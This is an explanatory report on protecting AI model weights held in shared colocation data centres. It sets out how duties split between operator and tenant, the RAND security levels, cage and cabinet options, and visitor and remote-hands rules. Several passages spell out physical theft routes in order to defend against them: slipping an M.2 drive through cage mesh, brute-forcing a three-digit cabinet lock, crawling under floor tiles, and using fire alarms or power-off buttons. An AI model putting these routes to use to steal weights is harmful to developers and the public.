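# Insider and cross-tenant risk in shared data centres that host AI model weights: the duties of operator and tenant

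## How shared data centres work and who can reach an AI developer's servers

A colocation data centre is a building whose operator rents out space, power and cooling to other companies. The operator manages the building's equipment, guards and access system, while each tenant installs and runs its own servers. AI developers use this space too, either as tenants or through a cloud company that is the tenant, so some of the servers hold model weights, the numbers set during an AI model's training.

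Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words) to run a model once one has it.

Keeping weights in a building that someone else runs and other companies use brings two risks beyond ordinary hacking over the internet. Insider risk is the danger that someone misuses access they were legitimately given; that person may work for the developer, the operator, a contractor or another tenant. Cross-tenant risk is the danger that one tenant, or its staff, reaches, observes or disrupts another tenant's systems. The size of each risk depends on details such as how much of the building the tenant rents, who owns the servers and who holds an access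 badge.

### From a cabinet to a whole building

The smallest unit a tenant rents is usually a cabinet, a lockable rack of servers in a row shared with other tenants, whose technicians work in the same aisle. Equinix, one of the largest operators, offers only one electronic access control for a cabinet, its own card-and-PIN reader, which is available only as a custom order. Its off-the-shelf "Secure Cabinet Express" has a combination lock that the tenant cannot modify. Equinix's cameras cover the entrances and aisles. A tenant that wants to see who opened its cabinet can order another camera, which takes up the top four slots of the rack and points straight down.

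A cage is a fenced and locked area of a data hall (a room of server racks) with its own door for the tenant. Equinix offers a two-person rule, under which the door opens only after two authorised people present their credentials within a set time. It can also set the door so that nobody can leave without badging out. One camera inside the cage faces the door as standard. The tenant can ask for all Equinix devices to be removed and can install its own system, but is then responsible for all access to the cage. Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency.

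Larger tenants occupy a private data hall, which has walls instead of a cage's mesh. EdgeCore's *Rules and Regulations* define a data hall as a suite that the customer leases inside a building that an EdgeCore affiliate owns and operates, so the corridor outside still belongs to the operator. The largest tenants occupy a whole building, where no other tenants' staff are present, but the operator's staff may well remain to run the chillers.

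Tenants share some rooms no matter how much floor space they rent. One is the meet-me room, where telephone and internet carriers connect their cables to the tenants'. Under the *MMR Policy Rules Regulations* (2025) of STACK, a data centre operator, carrier and client equipment sits together in this room, in designated racks or locking cabinets. Entry requires a card and a biometric check, and STACK keeps the camera recordings for 93 days. EdgeConneX, another operator, admits people to its meet-me rooms only with an escort that it arranges. Tenants may also share backup power equipment. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud (a company that rents out AI computing), says in its *2025 Annual Report* that whether it controls the generators and fuel tanks at its leased sites depends on the lease and the number of tenants.

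Unlike a cloud customer, a colocation tenant owns or controls its machines, and the operator has no account on them. CoreSite's *How Colocation Supports Compliance in Hybrid IT* says that the data centre provider does not access or manage a customer's systems or data, and Equinix's *Privacy Statement* gives the same assurance about data on customers' equipment. These assurances are believable as statements about logins and policy, but they do not prevent a technician from physically reaching the servers.

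A cloud customer, by contrast, rents machines that the cloud company owns, and the cloud company's administrators run the layer beneath the customer's software. CoreWeave offers servers without a hypervisor (the software that splits one machine among several customers) and, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, relies on separate data-processing chips to keep customers apart. So a developer that uses a GPU cloud in a colocation building shares the network with the cloud's other customers and the floor with the building operator's other tenants.

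### The chain from developer to building owner

Cloud partners own virtually all of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. OpenAI's partners are principally Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

Some of those partners own their buildings, but CoreWeave mostly rents. At the end of 2025 it ran 43 data centres with over 850 MW of active power. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes its existing space as leased or licensed from third parties, with a first development of its own under way in New Jersey. An arrangement in which a developer uses CoreWeave's servers therefore involves four parties: the developer, the GPU cloud, the data centre operator and the building owner.

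The last two are often one company, as at EdgeCore, and other links can be missing. Baxtel's trade directory entry *Valley Gamma* covers a Texas site that Oracle and OpenAI are planning under OpenAI's Stargate programme. OpenAI does not own the building, which is leased from Vantage Data Centers. A site in Atlanta that carries the name of the operator QTS has no separate cloud company. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 11,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 1,400 older ones there that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, Elon Musk's AI company) both owns and uses.

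Control over a data centre weakens with each contract between its operator and the AI developer. CoreWeave states in its *2025 Annual Report* that "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities", and that it reviews their security measures but cannot ensure that they will be sufficient. It lists malfeasance by employees, former employees and contractors among the risks. The passage is decent evidence of who controls access to the facilities, but not that such malfeasance has occurred, because lawyers write the risk factors in annual reports to cover nearly everything. The developer has even less control than the cloud company, since it normally has a contract with that company but none with the operator that guards the building.

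### Where the weights sit, and how large they are

The weights exist in several places at once. They are kept as files on storage servers, where RAND recommends encrypting them and holding all keys in a key management system. They then cross the network to the machines that train or run the model, and can be encrypted on the way. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its storage service also caches data on the GPU servers to speed up loading. If weights pass through such a cache, a copy may remain on machines whose parts technicians replace.

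Accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) must hold the weights in their own memory to compute with them. Disk and network encryption doesn't protect the weights there, because the chip has to work on the unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing is intended to close this gap by keeping data encrypted in memory and isolated from the host's software and administrators. Experimenters have probed its limits, and RAND thought in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production.

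During a training run, engineers periodically save copies of the run, called checkpoints, so that they do not lose weeks of work if it crashes.

Copies of the weights are also kept in different places for different purposes. RAND distinguishes five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, a developer's internal use, public service over the internet, and deployment at another organisation that runs the model itself. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to do this less. The big cloud providers also offer some models through their own services. Epoch AI estimates that roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025 went to running its Claude models on services hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and notes that a developer may lack operational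 control over such machines.

A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers) takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter, or 2 TB at two bytes. RAND likewise put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. Single server drives routinely hold more than that, so a complete copy fits on one drive small enough to carry in a coat pocket.

A full training checkpoint is larger, because resuming the run requires the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A standard setup with Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps three four-byte numbers for each parameter: a precise copy of the weight and two running averages. That is 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for the same trillion-parameter model, and 14 TB if the engineers also save the two-byte working copy. Smaller number formats reduce these sizes. The extra data is useful mainly for continuing the training, so a thief who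 only wants to run the model doesn't need it.

RAND counts the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice or prevent. Over a network, this is true only if someone monitors the traffic or has capped it. CoreWeave sells direct connections of 10, 100 and 400 gigabits per second. Two terabytes is 16,000 gigabits, so copying that much at full line speed takes about 27 minutes on the slowest connection and 40 seconds on the fastest. Size offers no protection if someone walks out with the drive, so the weights' security then depends on encryption.

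Weights are harder to carry off in GPU memory, which loses its contents when the power is cut. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 2 TB version of the example needs at least 25 H100s. Newer chips hold more, so fewer are needed.

### Who can get near them

A developer's researchers and engineers have the most direct access to the weights, and they seldom need to visit the data centre because they work over the network. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many of them should have this access. Some insisted on a drastic cut, for instance to the low tens of people, while others thought that unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

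The GPU cloud's staff install the servers, replace failed ones and maintain the software that manages them, so they normally hold both administrator rights and badges for the cloud's own halls or cages. CoreWeave had 2,189 employees at the end of 2025, though presumably only a fraction of them hold administrator rights or a badge.

An operator's technicians have no login, but their work takes them to the racks. They lay cables, test the fire system and do remote hands, meaning work on a tenant's equipment at the tenant's request. They may not need to ask the tenant before entering. Under Equinix's *Other operational changes* (2026), a notice posted in April 2026, staff enter cages and cabinets for installations, remote-hands orders and routine maintenance, such as changing a light, without seeking permission, unless the tenant has registered a space restriction. The notice dates the rule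 from 13 October but gives no year.

Security guards have broad access to a data centre but no reason to work inside its servers. They have considerable influence over who can physically reach those servers. At Equinix, security staff process the tickets for visits and enrol visitors in the access system. They also check outgoing equipment against a shipment ticket. If a patrol finds a cabinet open, Equinix staff close it and notify the tenant.

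Cleaners normally have access to the common areas, and to the halls on a schedule or with an escort, a person who stays with a visitor and is answerable for what the visitor does. Repair contractors' access varies more, because a chiller engineer needs the plant rooms and a hardware vendor's engineer needs the server itself. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, see hardware contractors as a weak point, because short-term local contractors swap servers constantly and one of them could put in an altered part. Their essay has no count of such workers and no case of one doing this, but its description of the job is fair, since these contractors are given access in order to replace components.

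Other tenants' staff and guests can also enter the building. Equinix admits a person who has an account with access permission, is named on a work visit or tour requested by the tenant's administrator, or is the escorted guest of an account holder with guest rights. At the entrance, Equinix checks photo identification, registers a biometric scan and a card for first-time contacts, and gives one-time visitors a temporary pass. The other tenants play no part in this admission process. Once inside, a tenant's engineer can legitimately be in the corridors, in that tenant's own space and, if that space is a cabinet in a shared row, in the aisle in front of other tenants' cabinets. Carriers' technicians can likewise legitimately be in the meet-me room.

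### The Security Levels

RAND's report also contains the five-level scale that people in the field commonly use to discuss such dangers. Each Security Level is defined by the attackers a system at that level can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Physical measures for the weights, each level adding to the last |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Data centres of cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guards; entry for authorised people only; restricted and logged visits |
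| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders; routine sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Heavier guarding; meticulous logs of all access; no devices near the servers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervision of everyone who enters; routine, rigorous device inspections |

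RAND's security levels first include insiders in the threat model at SL3. RAND excludes them at SL2, but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It based the levels on literature and expert interviews, not tests, and the experts agreed far more on SL1 and SL2 than on the higher levels. RAND also wrote the measures for AI companies and did not divide them between tenant and landlord. This is awkward in a colocation building, where an SL3 sweep for hidden devices should include a corridor that the tenant does not rent.

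Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people working towards SL5, used the scale in May 2025 to estimate that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. Her estimate was informal, no laboratory had publicly confirmed it, and it is now well over a year old. If she was right, most of these laboratories had only begun to defend against insiders to RAND's standard.

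### How much frontier AI runs in shared buildings

The largest sites appear to be dedicated to a single user, or nearly so. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of computing power, and it lists SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft as the owners of the five largest. A listed owner may own the hardware but not the building. The second largest is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at just over 1,000 MW. Amazon reportedly built it for Anthropic, so Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its sole or main user.

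A developer with a dedicated flagship data centre may still run much of its computing elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, New Carlisle had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s and an Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also has to itself, had about 200,000. It estimates Anthropic's total at over a million. On those central estimates, a third or more of Anthropic's computing was at other sites. The estimates do not cover the tenancy arrangements there.

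Some large campuses have more than one company on them. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, and Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, so rival developers depend on the same landlord, which also competes with them. It is impossible to tell from this data whether any of these companies share a hall, because Epoch AI counts buildings as much as 10 km apart as one data centre and does not distinguish campuses from single buildings.

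CoreWeave's sites are much smaller. Its 850 MW is spread across 43 sites, an average of about 20 MW each, or a fiftieth of New Carlisle, and a tenant can rent that much in part of someone else's building. Its *2025 Annual Report* mentions the "number of tenants involved", which suggests that some of the buildings have other occupants, but gives no figure. CoreWeave also explains that its smaller sites support inference, the running of finished models, close to users. This seems to matter more than the location of the training campuses, because inference requires the complete weights. A developer can train in its own building and still end up with copies of the weights in several smaller ones near large cities. *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders* claims that nine of the ten leading model providers rely on CoreWeave, but even a full list of customers would not show which model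 runs in which building.

Shah and Feldman write that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres and roughly a fifth of its computing capacity. They cite no source, and neither figure is specific to AI. Their scenario of an American company training its most advanced models inches away from a Chinese tenant's rack is probably the least likely version of the problem, given the size of the sites now used for such training. Inference and the work of smaller developers are more likely to share a building with other tenants, as are mid-sized clusters like SpaceXAI's at the QTS site in Atlanta. At the 1.45 kW per H100 that Epoch AI uses in its models, 11,000 chips draw about 16 MW, well within what one tenant among several might take. Globaia lists the owner and user of the chips, but not whether anyone else is in the building.

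Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered only 44 per cent of global AI computing when it had 86 sites. Because the project concentrates on the largest sites, the remainder presumably leans towards smaller ones, where sharing is easier. The company statements above give megawatts, owners and customers, but a developer worried about its neighbours needs to know how the floor is laid out and who has a badge to enter. Landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor, as Shah and Feldman observe, and they have good reason not to, since a public register of rooms holding frontier weights would help thieves. The developer therefore has to ask its cloud provider, which may in turn have to ask the operator.

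## Which security duties fall to the operator and which to the tenant

In most shared data centres, the operator secures the site and the building, and each tenant secures the space it rents and the equipment it puts there. Advice from the British government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), formerly the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), follows this division. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) assigns the perimeter, the site and the building to the operator in most cases. CPNI's *The data hall*, which covers the rooms inside, makes customers responsible for limiting who can reach their equipment, however secure the data centre is.

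If a developer rents servers from a GPU cloud, the tenant's duties fall to the cloud company.

NPSA recommends different defences against force and stealth. Against a forcible attack, a site should deter attackers, detect them early and delay them until guards can respond. Against espionage, NPSA recommends placing barriers, access controls and detection as close to the asset as possible, which it thinks also reduces insider risk. An insider copying model weights would normally rely on stealth, so the most important controls are those on the cage, the cabinet and the data, which the tenant has to choose and often pay for.

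The advice is general and consists largely of questions for customers to ask. When the British agencies first published it, Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, expected experienced operators to find it high-level and of little use, but tenants may find it more useful. NPSA says that operators should disclose their security details under a non-disclosure agreement at the tendering stage, when a tenant can still choose another operator.

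Equinix divides these duties in much the same way. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* makes a colocation customer responsible for most of the IT stack, including the data on its machines and the removal of that data. The customer also has to decide what firewalls, intrusion detection, encryption and key management it needs. Equinix takes on more if the customer buys more than space. In its managed private cloud, Equinix secures the platform up to and including the virtualisation layer.

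In 2021 an adviser to technology companies told Data Center Dynamics that companies often wrongly assume a colocation provider handles all their cybersecurity. Equinix's security chief at the time, Michael Montoya, acknowledged that the industry had no shared responsibility model for colocation companies that were starting to sell cloud services. Equinix now publishes one for its own services.

### Duties layer by layer

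The table gives the usual division in the British advice and in operators' published documents. A contract can move any of these duties.

| Layer | Operator | Tenant | Shared or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Fence, gates, outdoor cameras, covers on cable pits | Ask which threats the measures are meant to stop | How much the operator discloses after the contract is signed |
| Building | Guards, identity checks, plant rooms, building controls | Keep its list of authorised people up to date | Equipment waiting in the loading bay |
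| Hall | Doors and aisle cameras in a shared hall | Everything from the door inwards in a private hall | Plant inside the hall; service corridors |
| Cage | Fence, door and standard devices | Decide who may enter; order stronger controls | Gaps above and below the fence; emergency entry |
| Cabinet | Lock on a cabinet it supplies | Codes, seals, inspections | Master keys |
| Server | Only work the tenant requests | Installation, logins, updates, checks for tampering | Mistakes or misuse during requested work |
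| Network | Meet-me room and cables between rooms | Firewalls, monitoring, encryption | Cables outside the tenant's space |
| Data | None on a tenant's own machines | Encryption, keys, back-ups | Data in the operator's managed services |
| Disposal | Any destruction service it sells | Erase or destroy drives | Custody of a failed drive until its destruction |

Operators agree most clearly that the tenant manages its own access list. 365 Data Centers' *Policies & Procedures* gives each customer this responsibility. Under QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations*, which apply at all its sites, only people the customer has designated can grant access to the customer's space. QTS disables a badge after 180 days without use, but a badge that a former employee keeps using stays active, so the tenant has to remove leavers itself.

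Equinix leaves data removal at disposal to the customer. Failed drives make this harder because a tenant cannot erase a drive that no longer responds, though a specialist may still be able to read it. The risk is much lower if the tenant encrypted the drive and held the key elsewhere. Otherwise, the tenant should destroy failed drives on site or keep them in its own custody.

A SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's report on a service company's security controls, can make the tenant's duties look smaller than they are. Such a report usually lists complementary user controls, which customers are assumed to carry out themselves. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services*, which covers 18 German data centres in 2023, states that the company needs no such controls to meet its commitments. But on physical security, Digital Realty commits only to commercially reasonable industry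 standards, which it can meet even if a tenant leaves its cabinet open and its drives unencrypted. The report also leaves back-ups to customers, and Digital Realty advises them to review their access rights periodically.

### What Equinix includes and what it sells as an extra

A standard cage at Equinix has one door, one camera, biometric security and standard mesh, according to Equinix's *Private Cage Provisioning*. It also comes with power and a demarcation point, where the tenant's cables meet the building's. Most stronger controls, including two-person entry, dual-factor authentication and exit readers, require a custom order. Equinix reviews these orders and typically attaches conditions, which the tenant must accept before work begins, according to its *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*.

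The standard camera faces the door, so it can record who came in but probably little of what they did at the racks. A tenant can order more Equinix cameras to cover every row, selected rows or particular cabinets. It can also ask to install its own cameras, provided they film only its own space and do not use microphones or speakers. A tenant that does not want Equinix filming inside the cage can pay to have the standard camera moved outside.

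Equinix sets up the two-person rule only after the tenant submits a cage restriction and Equinix approves it. Equinix does not specify whom the two people must work for, so two colluding colleagues would satisfy the rule, as would two Equinix technicians if both had access. A tenant worried about the operator's staff should specify in its order that at least one of the two must be the tenant's own employee.

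Exit readers come in two types. A "procedural" reader records people who badge out but has no connection to the lock, so anyone can leave without using it. A "functional" reader requires people to badge out to open the door. The functional type gives a far better record of how long someone stayed, but it needs an emergency release and, where the local authority requires it, a link to the fire alarm.

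Tenants can use their own access system in two ways:

- They can add it to Equinix's. The tenant's device cannot open the door independently or override Equinix's system, and the tenant cannot manage its own biometric device. If it installs a card reader, it must give Equinix two cards for its sole use.
- They can replace Equinix's system. The tenant then answers for the results of any delay in getting in, as well as for access itself, and Equinix can still enter in an emergency.

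The operator can still enter the cage under either arrangement. With an added reader, the tenant can at least set an alarm for any use of Equinix's two cards. A tenant that replaces the system has its own record of ordinary entries, but it still needs to agree with Equinix on what counts as an emergency and how it will learn of an emergency entry. It should also inspect the cage after each one.

A cage tenant can also lock individual cabinets, either by ordering Equinix's card-and-PIN readers or by asking to install its own system. Cabinet locks protect the most sensitive servers from people who have a legitimate reason to be in the cage, such as an engineer replacing a network switch. A tenant in a shared row can order only Equinix's reader.

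Without that order, a cabinet in a shared row relies on a combination lock. Equinix's *Secure Cabinet* rules for cabinets that customers supply require front and rear doors with locks of at least three digits. A three-digit lock has 1,000 possible codes. Someone trying one every five seconds would find the right one in about 42 minutes on average and 83 minutes at most. The aisle cameras would probably record the attempt, but they would prevent it only if someone was watching live and intervened.

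### How other operators' options compare

Cages come with very different security features. The provider 11:11 Systems (2024) promises a metal fence and a lock and key. An ordinary key lock doesn't record who opened it. HPE's *Service Description* for a colocation service lists a card reader and a combined card and fingerprint reader as separate options. The Australian operator NEXTDC makes its cages from perforated steel panels, and its *Private cages* advertises electronic doors with biometric two-factor access, extra cameras and screens that block the view as available features.

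Camera arrangements also vary between data centres. QTS requires a formal review before a tenant can set up video surveillance, and the tenant may have to pay for material that blocks the camera's view of other areas. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which also hosts other organisations' equipment, has cameras at cage entrances and the ends of rows instead of intrusion alarms (SDSC, 2025). With no alarm to alert them, the operators who monitor the centre around the clock must spot an intrusion on camera.

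Digital Realty puts a card reader, a biometric reader or both on each suite. Its security, engineering and site management teams have access to master keys but may use them only in emergencies. If someone bypasses a reader with a master key, the system raises an alert and security staff investigate. This control is sensible against most misuse but weaker against a guard, because the security team both has access to the keys and investigates the alert. A tenant that received the alert directly could check independently.

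In *Is a Cage Really the Safest Physical Environment for Your Data?*, Expedient offers two-factor access on half and full racks in shared rows, and a camera in each cabinet. Expedient, which sells racks as well as cages, argues that tenants often overrate cages, because the American health-privacy rules and the payment-card standard require strong access control but not specifically a cage. It may well be right about compliance, but those rules protect medical records and card numbers, and someone trying to steal a frontier model might put far more effort into getting past a cabinet door.

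These documents mainly show what operators offer and require, and are weak evidence of what happens in practice. Digital Realty's report is stronger evidence of practice because its auditor, Schellman, tested the company's controls and concluded that they had operated effectively during 2023. However, Schellman relied on samples for some tests, and its conclusion applies only to one company's German sites.

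### Where a cage stops

Most Equinix cages have walls of steel mesh with two-inch (50 mm) openings, though some have solid walls, according to Equinix's *Private Cages*. An M.2 solid-state drive, a common type, is 22 mm wide and would fit through the mesh. It can hold several terabytes, enough for the 2 TB copy of a trillion-parameter model, so someone inside the cage could pass a copy to an accomplice in the aisle without carrying it through the door. Solid walls or a finer mesh would prevent this. NPSA recommends covering ventilation ducts with mesh for a similar reason, because someone could use them to pass material out of a secure area.

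The top and bottom of the cage are easier to overlook. Many data halls have a raised floor, made of removable tiles over a space for cables or cold air, and some also have a false ceiling. HPE lists one custom cage that runs from the raised floor to the false ceiling and another that runs "slab to slab", from the concrete below to the concrete above. The first kind can leave gaps under the tiles and above the ceiling panels, and a person may be able to get through either.

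*Shared cabinet "security"* (Sean, 2016), a post to a mailing list for network operators, describes both gaps. Sean's employer offered cages with an optional ceiling for customers who feared that someone would climb over. He wrote that nobody else could get into a locked cage "unless they crawl under the floor". A few customers had paid for solid walls around their space and added their own entry systems and surveillance. This is one employee's old account, but the HPE options suggest that other buildings have the same problem. Sean asked the list for examples of one customer attacking another but gave none.

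Operators restrict the lifting of floor tiles. QTS forbids tenants to lift a tile without permission, supervises any work below and bills the tenant for the supervision. Centersquare's *Data Center Work Rules* (2024) let contractors remove up to three floor tiles and three ceiling tiles at a time with permission. Tiles are usually about 60 cm square, so removing even one can make a hole big enough for a person. A barrier under the floor works even when no one is watching to enforce these rules. It has to let cold air through if the hall is cooled from below, which is one reason to agree on it before the operator builds the cage.

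Technicians may need to enter even a private hall to maintain cooling and power equipment, so CPNI suggests asking whether that equipment is outside the hall. It also advises tenants to put grilles on ventilation openings and cable runs that lead to their racks.

### Cables, meet-me rooms and the loading bay

A tenant's cables leave its cage and pass through space the tenant does not control. Sean noted that in an open row anyone could disconnect a cabinet's power at the overhead junction box or cut its fibre. CPNI recommends short cable runs and coded labels, so that an intruder cannot tell whose cable is whose. NPSA's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* suggests asking the operator to place a tenant's racks together, which also reduces the amount of cable crossing the building.

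Copper cables are also prone to crosstalk, in which a wire picks up data from another close to it. CPNI lists shielded cable, optical fibre and physical separation as defences. It adds that extra cameras and access readers can increase the risk because they bring more wiring. A tenant buying such devices should therefore keep their cables apart from those that carry sensitive data.

NPSA considers the meet-me room part of the tenant's boundary even though the tenant doesn't control it. Traffic passes between networks there and may not be encrypted. According to NPSA's *Meet-me room risks for users* (2023), tenants probably will not be able to inspect the room, so they should ask the operator whether visiting technicians have escorts, whether their work matches the work orders, and whether the operator's master keys open the racks.

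QTS admits customers to its meet-me rooms only if they lease space there and pay for an escort. Centersquare can dismiss employees who enter without authorisation. These rules should keep casual visitors out, but they do not protect against a technician with a valid work order. Digital Realty excluded its cross-connects, the cables that link one customer to another or to a carrier, from its audit report, so a tenant cannot rely on the audit to know whether they are secure. The tenant's best protection is to encrypt everything that leaves its cage. A saboteur could still cut the cable, so a service that must stay online also needs a second connection by a different route.

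The loading bay matters because equipment can wait there before it reaches the tenant's locked space. QTS accepts deliveries "only as an accommodation" to customers. It says it is not a bailee (someone with a legal duty to look after another person's goods) and accepts no responsibility for lost or damaged shipments. If a shipment stays in the holding area for five days, QTS may return it at the customer's expense. If QTS cannot reach the customer, or the customer does not pay for the return, QTS may give written notice, treat the goods as abandoned and sell them.

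QTS also requires customers to encrypt any data on equipment they ship to the data centre. A customer that does not is in material breach of contract and must cover QTS's resulting losses, without the usual limit on liability. Almost all the risk from a lost drive therefore falls on the tenant. A developer can avoid most of this risk by shipping blank drives and loading the weights later over an encrypted connection. It should still check the servers for tampering when they arrive, since encryption does not protect against altered components.

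### Power, cooling and fire systems

A building management system, the computer system that controls cooling, ventilation and other plant, normally belongs to the operator and serves many tenants. NPSA suggests that tenants ask whether their own networks connect to it, who can use it, whether staff run it from a secure room, and whether anyone has tested it for weaknesses. Digital Realty's engineers use an online system of this kind, and its command centres monitor critical alarms remotely. Remote connections are convenient for a company with many sites, but they also give an attacker more possible ways in.

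An executive at the operator Netrality told Data Center Dynamics in 2021 that attacks on building management systems were common and that hackers used these systems to get into the wider network, but he gave no figures. The usual remedy is to keep the systems on a separate network from customers' equipment, as the British IT company Six Degrees said it did. If the separation holds, an attacker who controls the cooling can shut down a training run but cannot use that access to read the weights. Researchers have also tested whether shared power and heat leak information between neighbouring tenants.

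Some shared controls can be misused without hacking. Where Centersquare's halls have emergency power-off buttons, they are at the exits on each floor, and pressing one cuts the power and air supply to a whole zone of the computer room. The buttons exist to save lives, so the operator cannot simply lock them away. Anyone in the hall can interrupt the work of every tenant in the zone, however strong the tenants' cages are.

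QTS requires everyone to leave at once when a fire alarm sounds, without collecting their belongings. If the alarm also releases a cage's lock, the cage may be unlocked and unattended. CPNI advises against wireless fire detection partly because an attacker could trigger it to make a second attack easier. A tenant should find out which of its doors unlock in an alarm, and ask the operator to check the cage before people return to the hall.

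### A cage and a single cabinet compared

Suppose a developer rents a cage from Equinix to run a finished model. Equinix's example cage has room for ten cabinets and a power limit of 45 kVA, or close to 45 kW for modern servers. At Epoch AI's figure of 1.45 kW per chip, this is enough for about 31 H100s. The 2 TB version of the trillion-parameter model needs at least 25, so even a modest cage can run it.

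A second developer rents one cabinet in a shared row. Equinix's *Secure Cabinet* describes a ready-made version whose power limit depends on the site and may be as low as 5 kVA, enough for about three H100s. The cabinet could not run the same model, but an ordinary storage server inside it could hold all the weights.

| Need | Tenant with a cage | Tenant with a cabinet in a shared row |
|---|---|---|
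| Barrier | Gets mesh as standard; asks for solid walls, a ceiling and an underfloor barrier | Gets locking front and rear doors; other tenants can use the aisle |
| Entry | Gets biometric security; orders the two-person rule and a functional exit reader | Gets a combination lock; orders the card-and-PIN reader, which is unavailable on the ready-made cabinet |
| Own access system | May install one, subject to approval | Not allowed |
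| Cameras | Gets one at the door; orders coverage of the rows | Gets coverage of aisles and entrances; orders one inside the cabinet |
| Routine visits by technicians | Registers a restriction that requires its permission | Registers a restriction that requires its permission |
| Signs of tampering | Puts seals on cabinets and cables and inspects them | Does the same, and inspects more often |
| Data | Encrypts drives and connections; controls the keys | Does the same, and keeps the keys outside the cabinet |

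The cage tenant has more to buy, but it can bring its protection fairly close to that of a small private room. It still depends on Equinix to limit emergency entry, supervise work under the floor and protect the building's power and cooling. It also needs its own staff, because a camera or a seal is of little use unless someone notices a problem and has the authority to stop the servers or send a person to look.

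The cabinet tenant should choose the configurable cabinet, since the lock on the ready-made one is fixed. The extra camera takes up almost a tenth of a common 42-unit cabinet. Even after these purchases, the tenant can't have its own lock, and Equinix offers the two-person rule only for private spaces. If the storage server can unlock its own drives whenever it restarts, a thief who takes the whole server may also get the weights. The tenant should therefore make the server request the key to its drives from another site, and should refuse the request after an unexplained loss of power or a broken seal until someone has inspected the machine.

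## Rules for visitors, escorts and remote hands

A cage protects its tenant only if the operator's staff open it for the right people. They open it for visitors and for remote-hands work, which the tenant orders from the operator's technicians. In both cases, the operator acts on a tenant's request, checking that it came from an authorised account and that the person at the door is the one named. It largely leaves the tenant to judge whether the visit or job is a good idea.

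### A visit from booking to departure

Equinix's three kinds of visitor follow different procedures, according to Equinix's *Visiting an IBX* (IBX is the company's name for its data centres):

- Permanent contacts, who have accounts with access rights, receive a permanent card from the security staff. After that they check in at a kiosk and pass through the turnstiles with the card, a biometric scan or both.
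- Work visitors come for a particular job that the tenant's administrator has booked. The name on the booking must match the visitor's government-issued ID.
- Guests arrive with a permanent contact, who adds them at the kiosk, and they sign an access form.

Under Equinix's *Scheduling a Work Visit*, one booking can cover ten people for 14 days. In the Americas, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it can give them round-the-clock access from the moment the administrator submits it. A vendor's engineer needs no account. The administrator enters the engineer's name and an email address or phone number, and Equinix sends a check-in QR code to that address or number.

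The visitor, who may arrive up to an hour early, calls security on an intercom, scans the code and shows ID. Staff may also screen people physically, for example with metal detectors, according to Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX*. The ID check confirms that the visitor is the person the tenant named, but not that the person is trustworthy, so a tenant that is careless about whom it names weakens the protection of everyone in a shared hall.

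Other operators emphasise different steps. At EdgeConneX, a visitor enters a PIN to reach a mantrap, a small space between two doors. Visitors who have signed up for text messages then receive a second code that works for 60 seconds, and others may have to identify themselves to the operations centre. NEXTDC's *Facility Rules*, dated March 2024, require an online course and a site tour before anyone may move around unescorted, and the training expires after 12 months. The training probably does more for safety than security, but it gives staff a chance to meet the person.

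After check-in, an Equinix work visitor either receives an access card or walks to the tenant's space with an escort. The escort is free, opens the cage or cabinet if the booking allows it, and can then leave. A tenant that wants someone to stay and supervise must place a separate remote-hands order, which Equinix recommends doing in advance to ensure someone is available. QTS calls the two services "drop" and "stay" escorts and charges its remote-hands fee for both. Equinix's *IBX Health and Safety Guide* advises people working alone to tell a colleague or a member of staff, which suggests that unaccompanied work is routine.

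Photographs can reveal rack labels, cable routes and types of lock. Equinix therefore requires consent for any recording, or will send a technician to take the pictures. QTS requires an approved application and a security escort for the photographer. EdgeConneX and DC BLOX let visitors photograph their own equipment. This is convenient, but a guard watching on a camera would struggle to tell whose rack a visitor is photographing.

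Equipment rules are designed mainly for servers. QTS sends all equipment except laptops through its receiving department and requires a pass from anyone dropping off or collecting goods in the warehouse. Laptops may come through the front entrance. Cologix's *Policies and Procedures* (2023) allows badge holders to carry equipment in through the front door unless it is too large. NEXTDC can ask to inspect bags. None of these rules would reliably stop someone from taking out a copy of the weights on a laptop or on a drive in a pocket.

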